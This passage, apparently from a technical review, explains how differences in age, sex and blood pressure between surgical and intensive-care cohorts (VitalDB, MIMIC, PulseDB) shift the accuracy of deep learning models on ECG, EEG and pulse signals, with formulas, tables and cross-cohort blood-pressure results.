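# How differences in age, sex and blood pressure between patient groups affect deep learning on ECG, EEG and pulse signals

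## The signals, the patient groups and the ways they differ

Deep learning models can estimate a patient's heart rhythm, sleep stage or blood pressure from signals that bedside monitors and wearable sensors already record. Developers usually train a model on one cohort, a group of patients recorded in one setting under one set of rules, such as people having surgery at a single hospital. Other hospitals then want to use the model on people who may be older, sicker or more often hypertensive. Any difference between the training data and the data the model later receives is called a distribution shift, and error often rises with it. It is easier to show that error rises than to establish how much of the rise comes from the patients themselves rather than from different monitors or data processing.

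### Three signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a small bump as the upper chambers activate (the P wave), a sharp spike as the lower chambers follow (the QRS complex) and a slower wave as the lower chambers recover (the T wave). An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the summed electrical activity of large numbers of neurons in the brain's cortex. The EEG signal is faint, 5 to 300 microvolts according to the 2026 review *Source-level motion artifact suppression in wearable electrodes*, and lies mostly between 0.5 and 100 cycles per second.

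Photoplethysmography (PPG) uses a sensor on the fingertip or wrist to shine light into the skin and measure how much the tissue absorbs. Absorption rises and falls with the volume of blood at each heartbeat. The resulting pulse wave has no pressure scale, so any blood pressure estimate from PPG has to be inferred from the wave's shape and timing.

Models use these signals for classification or estimation. Classification assigns a category, such as atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) from an ECG, or one of five sleep and wake stages from each 30 seconds of EEG. Estimation produces a number. For example, a network in *Electrocardiogram derived heart age models agreement, accuracy and predictive ability* (2026) estimates age from a ten-second ECG, with an average error of 6.9 years on its validation data. The most common target for PPG is blood pressure, because a working method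 would replace the inflatable cuff. *A Scoping Review of Deep Learning Methods for Photoplethysmography Data* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 460 deep learning papers, 154 of them on blood pressure.

### From a waveform to an answer

To a computer the signal is a list of numbers. Ten seconds at 125 samples per second gives 1,250 of them. A one-dimensional convolutional network, the design in 283 of those 460 papers, slides a short row of weights (a filter) along the list and computes at each position $t$

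$$h_t = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} w_j\, x_{t+j}\Big)$$

where $x$ is the signal, the $w_j$ are the filter's $k$ weights and $b$ is an offset. The output is large wherever the local stretch of signal resembles the filter's pattern, say a steep upstroke. In the networks of Fritzsche and Senner (2026), in *The role of dataset integrity, calibration and signal quality*, the first filters span 15 samples, or about 187 milliseconds, which is long enough to capture the peak of the pulse and the small notch after it.

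Each layer holds many filters. Pooling steps between layers merge neighbouring values, so filters in deeper layers cover a whole beat and then several beats. Many networks then average each filter's output over the entire recording, so the number of features doesn't depend on the recording's length. To estimate blood pressure, a final weighted sum of these features gives a value in mmHg. For classification, a function converts the weighted sum for each class into a score between 0 and 1.

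Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training examples. Wang, Mohseni and colleagues (2023), in *PulseDB*, tracked this error for a network estimating blood pressure. Within the first few passes through the data, the average error fell to zero, but the errors were still spread about as widely as the patients' blood pressures. The network at first predicted roughly the training group's average for everyone, and only later learned to vary its predictions between patients.

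Some networks are not given the patient's age or sex. Those in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation* (Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff, 2025) take only the pulse signal as input, so a patient's age can affect the blood pressure estimate only through the shape and timing of the pulse.

### VitalDB, MIMIC and PulseDB

VitalDB is an open database of surgical patients. *VitalDB, a high-fidelity multi-parameter vital signs database in surgical patients* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes 6,388 non-cardiac operations at Seoul National University Hospital in 2016 and 2017. The median age was 59 and 51% of the patients were men.

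MIMIC is a series of databases from the intensive care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers 38,597 adults from 2001 to 2012. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) reports that their median age was 65.8 years, 55.9% were men, and 11.5% of the hospital admissions ended in death. Only some of these patients have stored waveforms.

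PulseDB joins parts of both. Wang and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second segments and kept those with a usable ECG, PPG and arterial pressure trace. The pressure trace comes from a catheter inside an artery and supplies the correct answer for training. The result is 5,245,454 segments from 2,423 MIMIC patients and 2,938 VitalDB patients. (The PulseDB paper describes the VitalDB patients as intensive-care patients, which is a slip: the recordings come from operating theatres.)

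Moulaeifard and colleagues trained on a large portion of each half. Systolic pressure (SBP) is the peak at each heartbeat, and diastolic pressure (DBP) is the low point between beats. The patients compare as follows.

| | VitalDB half (surgery) | MIMIC half (intensive care) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,553 | 1,474 |
| Age, years (mean ± standard deviation) | 58.7 ± 15.1 | 61.2 ± 15.3 |
| Women | 41.8% | 45.9% |
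| SBP, mmHg (mean ± standard deviation) | 115.6 ± 18.9 | 123.3 ± 23.0 |
| DBP, mmHg (mean ± standard deviation) | 63.0 ± 12.1 | 61.6 ± 13.5 |

Most patients in one half would look ordinary in the other. Average age differs by only two and a half years, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the share of women differs by four percentage points. The difference in systolic pressure is larger. It is 7.7 mmHg higher in the MIMIC half, a little over a third of a standard deviation, and also varies more widely there. Diastolic pressure is slightly lower in the MIMIC half, so the gap between systolic and diastolic pressure is about 62 mmHg in these intensive care patients and 53 mmHg in the surgical patients. That is a larger difference than either pressure shows alone.

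Patient selection affects these averages. PulseDB includes only patients with an arterial catheter, and *Causal Effect and Personalization of Intraoperative Hypotension Burden*, a 2026 analysis of VitalDB, had to exclude 2,578 cases that lacked one. The balanced training and test sets of Wang and colleagues also require at least 400 clean segments per patient, which is over an hour of good signal. Women make up 49% of VitalDB as a whole but 42% of the half in the table. The full databases differ by almost seven years in median age, but the PulseDB halves are much closer. A drop in accuracy between the halves is therefore poor evidence about age or sex, because the halves differ too little in either to explain much of it.

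Mean systolic blood pressure in PulseDB is 121.4 mmHg across all segments but 117.8 mmHg when each patient counts once, because some patients contribute far more segments than others.

### What else changes between theatre and intensive care

The obvious difference between surgical and intensive-care patients is treatment. In VitalDB, 95% of cases involved general anaesthesia, with propofol from a pump in 55% and the opioid remifentanil in 76%. Anaesthetics slow the EEG and tend to lower blood pressure, and anaesthetists counter the fall with vasoactive drugs, which tighten or relax the blood vessels. Most of these patients are also on a ventilator, which makes the pulse swell and shrink with each breath. Intensive-care patients may be awake or sedated, with or without a ventilator, and can be on vasoactive drips for days.

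The patients' illnesses also differ, though less sharply than the labels "surgical" and "intensive care" suggest. Circulatory disease was the main diagnosis in 37% of MIMIC-III stays, whereas VitalDB includes no heart surgery. Yet about half of the MIMIC-III adults first entered a surgical, trauma or cardiac-surgery recovery unit. For them, the difference from VitalDB is partly that similar people were recorded at a different stage of care. The two sources barely overlap in ethnicity. Lee and colleagues warn that all their data come from one institution and one (Asian) population. In *MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG* (Moulaeifard, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), a large set of pulse recordings from MIMIC-III, 72% of patients are White and 2.8% are Asian.

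The recording equipment also differs between datasets. Every VitalDB case used a GE monitor, and the pulse and ECG waveforms have 500 samples per second. Philips monitors recorded the waveforms of the earlier MIMIC-II release at 125 samples per second, according to *Multiple Physiological Signals Fusion Techniques for Improving Heartbeat Detection*. Wang and colleagues reduced the VitalDB signals to 125 to match, but this does not undo the effects of each manufacturer's filters. Some researchers also filter the signals themselves. Moulaeifard, Aston and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram*, keep only the part of the pulse signal between 0.5 and 8 cycles per second, while VitalDB includes the noise from electric surgical tools by design. The length of monitoring differs too. The median VitalDB recording lasts 165 minutes, while the median intensive-care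 stay lasts 2.1 days, long enough for a patient's condition to change several times.

A recording fault can look like a difference between patients. In the MIMIC half of PulseDB, the ECG, pulse and pressure traces can be out of step by a varying delay of up to half a second. Fritzsche and Senner trained the same networks on each half and got better results from the VitalDB half in nearly every comparison. They attribute this mainly to the delays, because their networks use the time from heartbeat to pulse as an input. They add that unstable circulation and heavier medication in intensive care could also make that time less informative. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations. A delay between ECG and pulse can't explain a gap in results for a model that uses only the pulse, so such models give clearer evidence on this question.

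### Kinds of shift

*Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification* (Ballas and Diou, 2023) defines a domain as a set of pairs $(x, y)$ drawn from one joint probability distribution $P(x,y)$, where $x$ is a signal and $y$ is its correct label. The data from one hospital, device or age group can form a domain.

Under covariate shift, the mix of signals $P(x)$ changes, but the relation between signal and answer, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a new hospital may have more patients with the pulse shapes typical of old age, but each shape still corresponds to the same blood pressure.

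Label shift is a change in how common each label is, $P(y)$, while the distribution of signals for each label, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, the share of patients with hypertension might double while the pulse signals of hypertensive patients look the same as before.

In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. This happens, for example, when a drug narrows the arteries so that a pulse shape associated with normal blood pressure in the training group is now associated with high blood pressure.

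Real cohorts mix all of these shifts, and how a change is classified depends on the model's inputs. If the inputs included a list of each patient's drugs, more patients on a given drug would be a covariate shift. If the list is left out, the same change can appear as concept shift, which can't be fully corrected using the pulse signal alone.

### Tests and measures

An in-distribution test uses held-out data from the training source, such as training on some Seoul patients and testing on others. An out-of-distribution test uses data from another source, such as Boston. In-distribution tests vary in difficulty. The calibration-based test in PulseDB uses new segments from patients in the training set, so a network can do better by memorising those patients. The calibration-free test is harder because it uses new patients.

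A third PulseDB test set follows the rules of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which require many very high and very low pressures. Its mean SBP is 131.5 mmHg, compared with 118.6 in the training set, though both sets come from the same two hospitals and monitors. The difference between them is therefore about as close to pure label shift as these data allow.

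Three measures recur in the studies. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the miss,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|,$$

so estimates of 118 and 131 mmHg for true values of 120 and 125 give an MAE of 4. It depends on how varied the patients are as well as on the model. Giving every patient the same median value produces an SBP error of 14.9 mmHg on new VitalDB patients and 17.7 on new MIMIC patients, so a raw comparison of MAE between the cohorts starts out tilted.

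For a classifier, AUROC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.96 for atrial fibrillation means that the model ranks 96% of such pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Unlike MAE, AUROC does not change under pure label shift between two classes, because the proportion of positive cases changes but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. A model can therefore have a good AUROC in a new hospital even if its alarm threshold is badly placed.

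Earth mover's distance (EMD) compares two cohorts rather than a model with the truth. For blood pressure it is the average number of mmHg by which one distribution must move to match the other, or

$$\text{EMD} = \int |F_1(p) - F_2(p)|\,dp,$$

where $F_1(p)$ and $F_2(p)$ are the shares of each cohort with pressure at or below $p$. If one group's pressures were the other's plus 5 mmHg throughout, the EMD would be 5. It can never be smaller than the difference between the means, so for SBP in the two PulseDB halves it is at least 7.7.

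Remedies differ in how much information they need about a new cohort. The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises average error on the pooled training data. Domain generalisation tries to do better than ERM without data from the new cohort, for instance by training on five hospitals in a way that favours patterns common to all five. Domain adaptation uses some information from the new cohort, such as a few hundred of its recordings, with or without correct answers. Moulaeifard and colleagues, for example, use only the distribution of blood pressures in the new cohort.

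### What each kind of evidence can separate

Testing a model at a different hospital shows the total change in accuracy, which is what a buyer cares about, but not how much of that change comes from patients, devices or processing. Even the labels may differ. Moulaeifard, Aston and colleagues found that AUROC for normal heart rhythm fell from 0.93 to 0.83 on an outside dataset. They note that one possible reason is that their model distinguished four subtypes where the outside data had a single class. When they trained a model on the coarser category, AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.89.

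Comparing subgroups within one cohort, such as older and younger patients, keeps the hospital the same, and usually the monitors and processing too. But the subgroups can still differ in other ways. Older patients are sicker on average and take more drugs. Their signals may also be harder to interpret, in which case adding more older patients to the training data would not close the gap in model performance.

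Experiments that vary the makeup of the training group come closest to isolating a cause. For example, a researcher trains one copy of a network on a group that is 20% women and another on a group of the same size that is 80% women, then tests both on the same people. Any difference beyond chance comes from the composition of the training data. However, traits correlated with sex also vary between the training groups, and the contrast between 20% and 80% may be far more extreme than the difference between any two real hospitals.

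Testing a fix gives only indirect evidence of what caused a model's errors. If weighting the training data to match a new group's blood pressures lowers the error, the difference in blood pressure was probably part of the problem. But patients with higher blood pressure also differ in age and illness, so the weighting changes the mix of those too, and this may explain some of the improvement.

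## Why a different mix of patients changes a model's error

Age, sex and blood pressure alter the signals a network receives, so a cohort with more old people, more women or more hypertension produces a different mix of waveforms, even when the monitors and processing are the same. Most of these changes are small compared with the variation between people, but a few are large enough for a network to mistake one for another, such as the effect of an old artery for that of high blood pressure.

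### The ECG

Palhares, Marcolino and colleagues (2017), in *Normal limits of the electrocardiogram derived from a large database*, measured 486,014 ECGs from primary care patients in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. They left out people with known heart disease, people on medication and clearly abnormal traces. In the remaining patients, ECG timing changes slowly with age. The median PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, is 148 ms in men in their twenties and 158 ms in men in their seventies. This 10 ms difference is small compared with the variation among the younger men, the middle 96% of whom range from 110 to 200 ms. The top of that range rises more, to 230 ms in the older men, so a fixed limit of 200 ms would flag 2% of these healthy young men and a larger share of the healthy old ones.

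The electrical axis, the main direction in which activation spreads through the lower chambers, changes more with age. Its median falls from 59 degrees in men in their twenties to 18 degrees in men in their seventies (56 to 17 in women). This drop is about a third of the normal range for young men, and it alters the relative height of the QRS spike across the limb leads.

QRS and QT durations differ more between the sexes in young adults than in older ones. In the Brazilian data, the median QRS complex among people in their twenties lasts 96 ms in men and 88 ms in women. The QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, is 400 ms in men and 411 ms in women after correction for heart rate. Among people in their seventies, the gaps are 4 ms for QRS and 8 ms for QT. The QT difference is therefore smaller but still present at that age, although the 2025 review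 *QT interval prolongation* describes it as disappearing in the elderly. In a much smaller sample of 313 Nigerian adults, *Sex and Age Differences in Electrocardiographic Parameters Among Adults With Normal ECGs* (2026) found QRS complexes 6.1 ms wider in younger men than in younger women, and 1 ms wider in older men than in older women.

Amplitudes can differ by far more than timings. *Frequent coexistence of early repolarization pattern, J‐point elevation, and high Sokolow‐Lyon voltage* reports that the median voltage at the J-point, where the QRS complex ends, is 0.18 mV in one chest lead in men in their twenties and 0.06 mV in women of the same age. A raised J-point can indicate a blocked coronary artery, so the same voltage may be ordinary in a young man and suspicious in a young woman. A network trained mostly on one sex has few examples to learn this from.

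Years of high blood pressure thicken the heart muscle, which changes the ECG. In *Causal Pathways from Blood Pressure to Larger QRS Amplitudes*, Van Der Ende, Hendriks and colleagues (2018) tested whether this effect is causal by using inherited gene variants that raise blood pressure, so people's habits should have little influence on the result. Each additional mmHg of systolic blood pressure (SBP) raised the Cornell product, a measure of QRS voltage multiplied by duration, by 9.77 mm·ms, and they found no effect on duration alone. A difference of 20 mmHg would add about 195 mm·ms, while a common cut-off for an enlarged left ventricle is 2,440. In *Use of Electrocardiography to Predict Future Development of Hypertension*, the correlation between such voltage measures and SBP was only about 0.17 after adjustment for age, sex and other traits, equivalent to about 3% of the variation. ECG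 amplitude is therefore only a weak indicator of long-term blood pressure, and alone it is of little use for detecting a sudden drop during surgery.

### The pulse wave

Blood pressure and age are much harder to tell apart in the pulse. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave down the aorta, and part of it reflects where arteries branch and narrow. The pulse at the fingertip combines the outgoing wave with these reflections, so its shape depends on how fast the waves travel. The Moens–Korteweg equation, which *Clinical validation of comprehensive time- and frequency-domain photoplethysmography features* (2025) invokes to explain pulse shape in hypertension, gives the speed as

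$$c = \sqrt{\frac{E\,h}{\rho\,d}}$$

where $E$ is the stiffness of the artery wall, $h$ its thickness, $d$ the inner diameter of the artery and $\rho$ the density of blood. Stiffness rises with age, as collagen takes over from elastic fibres. It also rises with blood pressure, because a stretched wall resists further stretching.

*Aortic Stiffness* (Angoff, Mosarla and Tsao, 2021) reprints reference speeds from 11,092 Europeans who had no cardiovascular disease and took no drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol. Part of its table follows, with average speeds in metres per second.

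| Age | Optimal blood pressure | Grade I hypertension | Grade II or III hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| 50–59 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 70 and over | 10.4 | 12.9 | 14.0 |

Pulse waves travel faster in the average person over 70 with optimal blood pressure than in the average person under 30 with severe hypertension. The average time to travel one metre of artery falls from 164 ms in the table's slowest group to 71 ms in its fastest. Individuals vary widely within each group, from 5.2 to 15.6 m/s among people over 70 with optimal pressure. Baier, Teren and colleagues (2018), in *Parameters of pulse wave velocity*, also found that age and blood pressure had the most influence on wave speed in 8,509 German adults, explaining more than 18% of the variation.

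Faster reflections reach the fingertip earlier and merge with the main peak. The review *Assessing hemodynamics from the photoplethysmogram to gain insights into vascular age* reports that the notch and second bump on the downslope, common in young adults, fade with age and are usually invisible in the elderly.

For a blood pressure model, it matters whether age still changes the pulse when pressure is the same. In *Age-associated photoplethysmographic features across systolic blood pressure strata*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,163 cardiology outpatients in Taiwan into four bands of systolic blood pressure and compared patients under 65 with older ones within each band. One of their measures was the width of the pulse at half its height, as a fraction of the beat's duration.

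| SBP, mmHg | Width, under 65 | Width, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or less | 0.202 | 0.212 |
| 121–139 | 0.206 | 0.222 |
| 140–159 | 0.212 | 0.224 |
| 160 or more | 0.214 | 0.240 |

On this measure, the average older patient with an SBP of 120 or less matches the average younger patient with an SBP of 140 to 159. Widths measured lower on the pulse give nearly the same match. A network that relied on width, had no information about age and was trained mostly on younger patients would tend to classify a healthy older person's pulse as hypertensive, which would be a case of concept shift.

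A real network receives the whole waveform, so it can use features that separate age from pressure better than width does. The rise to the peak takes 0.19 seconds in younger patients in both the lowest and the highest blood pressure bands, compared with 0.21 and 0.23 seconds in older patients, so it reflects age more than pressure. All these features were still linked to age after adjustment for SBP, sex, weight, other illnesses and blood pressure drugs. But age and these other factors together explained at most about a fifth of the variation in any feature, and the patients all had heart disease, with many on treatment.

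Being female changes the shape of the pulse in the same direction as ageing. Choi and Park (2022), in *Variations in the Second Derivative of a Photoplethysmogram with Age*, recorded 292 healthy Koreans aged 19 to 69 and computed an ageing index from the curvature of the pulse. The index rose by 0.016 a year and averaged −0.33 in women and −0.52 in men of the same average age, a difference equal to about 12 years of ageing. Choi and Park attributed it to women's shorter and narrower arteries. The review *Vascular ageing* likewise reports a stronger reflected wave in women than in men in every decade of adult life.

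### The EEG

EEG rhythms change with age too. The alpha rhythm, which appears over the back of the head when a relaxed person closes their eyes, runs at about 10 cycles per second in young adults and tends to slow in old age. People also get less deep sleep as they age, and the large slow waves that define it become smaller.

Smaller waves also affect the sleep-stage labels. Under the standard scoring rules, a 30-second stretch counts as deep sleep only if slow waves of more than 75 microvolts fill at least a fifth of it. An older sleeper's waves can fall below 75 microvolts while keeping their slow rhythm, and the stretch is then labelled as lighter sleep. A network that depends more on the waves' rhythm than on their height could disagree with the human scorer more often in older people. Within its normal range, blood pressure has little direct effect on the EEG, because the brain's vessels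 widen or narrow to keep blood flow steady.

### Age and sex as shortcuts

Several groups have trained networks, including the heart-age network described earlier, to predict patients' age or sex from their ECGs. Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Electrocardiographic sex index*, trained one to predict sex using ECGs from a hospital system in North Carolina. It reached an AUROC of 0.947 on held-out patients there and 0.916 on patients from two Chinese hospitals, so most of what it had learned was not specific to one site. The gap between its scores for men and women narrowed with age, as did the gaps in the Brazilian measurements.

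ECGs from children help show where this information comes from. O'Sullivan, Anjewierden and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric sex estimation using AI-enabled ECG analysis*, trained a network on ECGs from a cohort of 90,133 patients aged 18 or under. Its AUROC was 0.65 up to age 7, 0.88 from 8 to 14 and 0.98 from 15 to 18. (The abstract gives slightly higher figures for the two younger groups.) Hormones and the changes in body shape they bring are a better explanation for this rise than a clue in the hospital's paperwork or equipment, which would probably not strengthen so sharply at puberty.

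A network trained for diagnosis can use age or sex as a shortcut, a feature that helps in training because it correlates with the diagnosis in the training data. Suppose most training patients with atrial fibrillation are over 70 and most of the others are under 50. Signs of an older heart then help predict atrial fibrillation, so training pushes the network to use them. On a geriatric ward, nearly everyone has those signs, so they no longer distinguish patients with atrial fibrillation from those without it and may cause false positives.

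It is harder to show that diagnostic networks use age and sex as shortcuts. Chen and Seita (2026), in *TIBECG*, trained a classifier on nine ECG diagnoses without giving it age or sex, then trained a second network to predict both traits from the classifier's nine scores. The second network reached an AUROC of 0.67 for sex and an average error of 13.9 years for age, compared with 0.79 and 11.1 years from the full single-lead signal. The diagnostic scores therefore contain demographic information. But atrial fibrillation is more common in older people, so even a classifier that used no shortcut would produce scores related to age. Testing whether a classifier uses a shortcut requires an experiment that changes the link between age and diagnosis in the training data.

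Shortcuts can also help. If age raises the risk of a disease equally in every population, a model that uses age diagnoses the disease better in all of them. Using age makes diagnosis worse where the link between age and disease differs from that in the training cohort.

### Shares and errors

The effect of patient mix on average error is a weighted sum. Divide a cohort into groups that don't overlap, such as age bands. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the cohort and the model's average error in it is $e_g$, the error in the whole cohort is

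$$E = \sum_g p_g\, e_g$$

If a model has an error of 10 mmHg in patients under 65 and 14 mmHg in older patients, its overall error in a surgical cohort where 70% of patients are under 65 is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 = 11.2 mmHg. In an intensive care unit where only 40% are under 65, the overall error rises to 12.4 mmHg, even if the error in each age group stays the same. If the older patients there are also sicker than those in the surgical cohort, and the model's error in them is 18 mmHg, the overall error becomes 14.8 mmHg. The change in age mix then accounts for 1.2 mmHg of the 3.6 mmHg rise, and the larger error in older patients accounts for the other 2.4 mmHg.

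Writing the new cohort's values with a prime, the general version is

$$E' - E = \sum_g (p'_g - p_g)\,e_g \;+\; \sum_g p'_g\,(e'_g - e_g)$$

A change in the groups' shares alone cannot raise the total error above that of the worst group, here 14 mmHg. If a model's error is higher than that in a new hospital, the error within at least one group must have risen. Small differences in mix have little effect. The share of women differs by about four percentage points between the two halves of PulseDB. Even if a model's error were 5 mmHg larger in women than in men, this difference would add only about 0.2 mmHg to the total error.

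How much of a change in error an analyst attributes to patient mix depends on how they group the patients. Among the over-65s, the new cohort may have a higher proportion of people who are over 80 or have severe hypertension. An analyst who uses only two age bands will count the effect as a larger error within the older group, while one who uses finer groups would count it as a change in patient mix.

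AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it. The two patients can come from different groups, so a cohort's AUROC isn't simply an average of the AUROCs within each group. Suppose a classifier for atrial fibrillation ranks 85% of pairs correctly when both patients are of similar age, and 97% when an old patient with the condition is paired with a young one without it. In a cohort with equal numbers of each kind of pair, AUROC is 0.91. On a geriatric ward, where all pairs are of similar age, it falls to 0.85, even though the classifier ranks those pairs as accurately as before.

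### The pull towards the training average

A model's error for a patient group can change even if the group's pulse signals stay the same, because the model's estimates depend partly on the average blood pressure in its training data. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained their networks to minimise squared error, which is lowest when each estimate is the average pressure of all training patients with a similar pulse. When the pulse carries little information about blood pressure, that average is close to the mean of the whole training group.

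A simple model gives the size of the effect. Let true pressures $y$ in the training cohort follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_{\text{train}}$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose that the pulse supplies a noisy reading $x = y + \text{noise}$, and that the noise has variance $\tau^2$ and doesn't depend on $y$. The best estimate is then

$$\hat{y} = \mu_{\text{train}} + r\,(x - \mu_{\text{train}}), \qquad r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

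where $r$ is the share of the variance in pressure that the signal explains. For a patient with true pressure $y$ the noise averages out, and the mean error is $(1-r)(\mu_{\text{train}} - y)$. With a perfect signal, $r$ is 1 and the error vanishes. With a useless one, $r$ is 0 and everyone gets the training average. Averaging over a new cohort gives

$$\text{mean error} = (1 - r)\,(\mu_{\text{train}} - \mu_{\text{new}})$$

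The example that follows is a rough calculation from the numbers Moulaeifard and colleagues published, and does not appear in their paper. Their network trained on VitalDB had an MAE of 12.70 mmHg for SBP in new VitalDB patients, against 14.88 for a constant guess at the median. If errors follow a bell curve, the ratio of the two is $\sqrt{1-r}$, so

$$r \approx 1 - \left(\frac{12.70}{14.88}\right)^2 \approx 0.27$$

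The pulse signal explains only about a quarter of the variance in systolic blood pressure (SBP), and estimates are, on average, nearly three quarters of the way from the true value to the VitalDB mean of 115.6 mmHg. Patients with a true SBP of 160 mmHg get an average estimate of about 128, and those at 85, which is dangerously low for many people, get about 107. These errors cancel when averaged over the VitalDB patients, so a test on similar patients can show almost no overall bias.

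In a cohort with higher pressures they no longer cancel. Sensors, a set of intensive-care recordings, has a mean SBP of 134.4 mmHg and a standard deviation of 21.8. The formula gives a mean error of 0.73 × (115.6 − 134.4), or about −13.7 mmHg. The spread of the errors around that mean has two parts, one from the variation in true pressure and one from the noise in the signal:

$$s^2 = (1-r)^2\,\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + r(1-r)\,\sigma_{\text{train}}^2$$

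With a VitalDB standard deviation of 18.9, $s$ is about 18.0. A bell curve with mean −13.7 and standard deviation 18.0 has an average absolute value of 18.3 mmHg, close to the error of 18.45 mmHg that Moulaeifard and colleagues measured on Sensors.

The close match is partly luck. For UCI, another external dataset, the same calculation gives an expected error of 13.6 mmHg, but the measured error was 25.05 mmHg. Predicting 115.6 mmHg every time would have given an error of only about 16.7 mmHg, so the model's tendency to predict values near the average cannot fully explain the result. Something else about the signals or their processing must differ.

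The AAMI test set in PulseDB comes close to pure label shift, so it is a fairer test of the formula. Its mean SBP is 12.9 mmHg higher than the training set's. For a network trained on both halves, $r$ is about 0.28 and the formula predicts a mean error of −9.3 mmHg. In the AAMI tests, the networks' estimates were typically more than 10 mmHg too low on average, while in most of the other tests the mean error was within 5 mmHg of zero. Moulaeifard and colleagues also think the difference in blood pressure probably caused the low estimates.

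The calculation assumes pure label shift, and the Taiwanese measurements show that this assumption fails when the cohorts differ in age. It also assumes bell-shaped distributions and equal noise at every pressure, and it takes $r$ from a single test on 144 patients. Even so, it predicts that a model with a weak signal will underestimate pressure in a more hypertensive cohort and overestimate it in a healthier one. Giving more weight to hypertensive patients in training should therefore reduce the bias in the hypertensive cohort but make estimates somewhat less accurate for patients with normal pressure.

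### When a condition becomes rarer

A classifier depends on its training mix in a similar way. The table shows example results per 1,000 patients for a classifier that detects atrial fibrillation with a sensitivity of 0.92 (it detects 92% of cases) and a specificity of 0.98 (it correctly rules out the condition in 98% of people without it). It compares a cardiology ward, where 20% of patients have atrial fibrillation, with a general clinic, where 2% do.

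| | Cardiology ward | General clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 184 | 18.4 |
| False alarms | 16 | 19.6 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 92% | 48% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 96.8% | 97.9% |

More than half the alarms in the clinic are false, even though the classifier responds to each kind of patient exactly as before. Its AUROC is the same in both places and its overall accuracy is slightly higher in the clinic, so a buyer could not detect the problem from either figure.

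The scores also become misleading as probabilities. If a score of 0.5 means an even chance of atrial fibrillation on the ward, it means a chance of about 7.5% in the clinic, because the odds before the test are about 12 times lower there. A hospital that knows how common the condition is among its patients can correct for this by rescaling the odds, as long as ECGs with atrial fibrillation look the same in both places, and so do ECGs without it. They may not, because patients on a cardiology ward often have more advanced disease, which can be easier to detect, and those without atrial fibrillation may have other heart problems that resemble it. Sensitivity and specificity would then change along with prevalence.

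## Blood pressure models moved between surgical, intensive-care and other patients

Blood pressure estimation from the pulse signal (PPG) has the most thorough tests of models moved between patient groups. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained networks on the surgical (VitalDB) and intensive-care (MIMIC) halves of PulseDB, then tested them on both halves and on four outside datasets.

### Five networks on familiar kinds of patient

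Moulaeifard and colleagues trained each of the five networks on nine versions of the data: VitalDB, MIMIC or both, each split by PulseDB's calibration-based, calibration-free or AAMI rules. LeNet1D is a shallow convolutional network. XResNet1d50 and XResNet1d101 are much deeper, with connections that let the signal skip groups of layers. Inception1D runs filters of several lengths side by side. S4 is instead a state space model, which carries a running summary along the signal and can link beats that are far apart.

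The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) for systolic blood pressure (SBP) in mmHg under the calibration-free rules, where every test patient is new but comes from the same source as the training patients.

| | VitalDB | MIMIC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess at the median | 14.88 | 17.69 | 16.48 |
| LeNet1D | 12.37 | 15.41 | 13.88 |
| XResNet1d50 | 12.40 | 15.36 | 14.12 |
| XResNet1d101 | 12.70 | 15.47 | 13.97 |
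| Inception1D | 14.54 | 17.46 | 13.71 |
| S4 | 12.39 | 17.79 | 13.76 |

Four of the five networks are within 0.4 mmHg of each other on VitalDB, and the smallest does as well as any. They beat a constant guess by only 2 to 2.5 mmHg. On MIMIC, Inception1D and S4 are almost no better than the constant guess. Depth helps mainly when the test segments come from patients in the training set. In that case, XResNet1d101 has an error of 9.52 mmHg on MIMIC, against 14.37 for LeNet1D, probably because a larger network can memorise more about individual patients.

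The AAMI tests, which include many very high and very low pressures, are harder. Networks trained on both halves had errors of 18.2 to 20.5 mmHg, compared with 25.5 mmHg for the constant guess. Moulaeifard and colleagues used XResNet1d101 for all the results below.

### Between surgery and intensive care

| Trained on | New VitalDB patients | New MIMIC patients |
|---|---|---|
| VitalDB | 12.70 | 20.29 |
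| MIMIC | 14.87 | 15.47 |
| Both | 12.58 | 15.45 |
| Constant guess at the median | 14.88 | 17.69 |

The error of the network trained on surgical patients rises by 7.6 mmHg when it is tested on intensive-care patients from MIMIC. Part of that rise occurs because blood pressure varies more among MIMIC patients. Even a network trained on other MIMIC patients has an error of 15.47 mmHg, which is 4.8 mmHg lower than the surgical network's error on MIMIC. Training on a different patient group accounts for that 4.8 mmHg.

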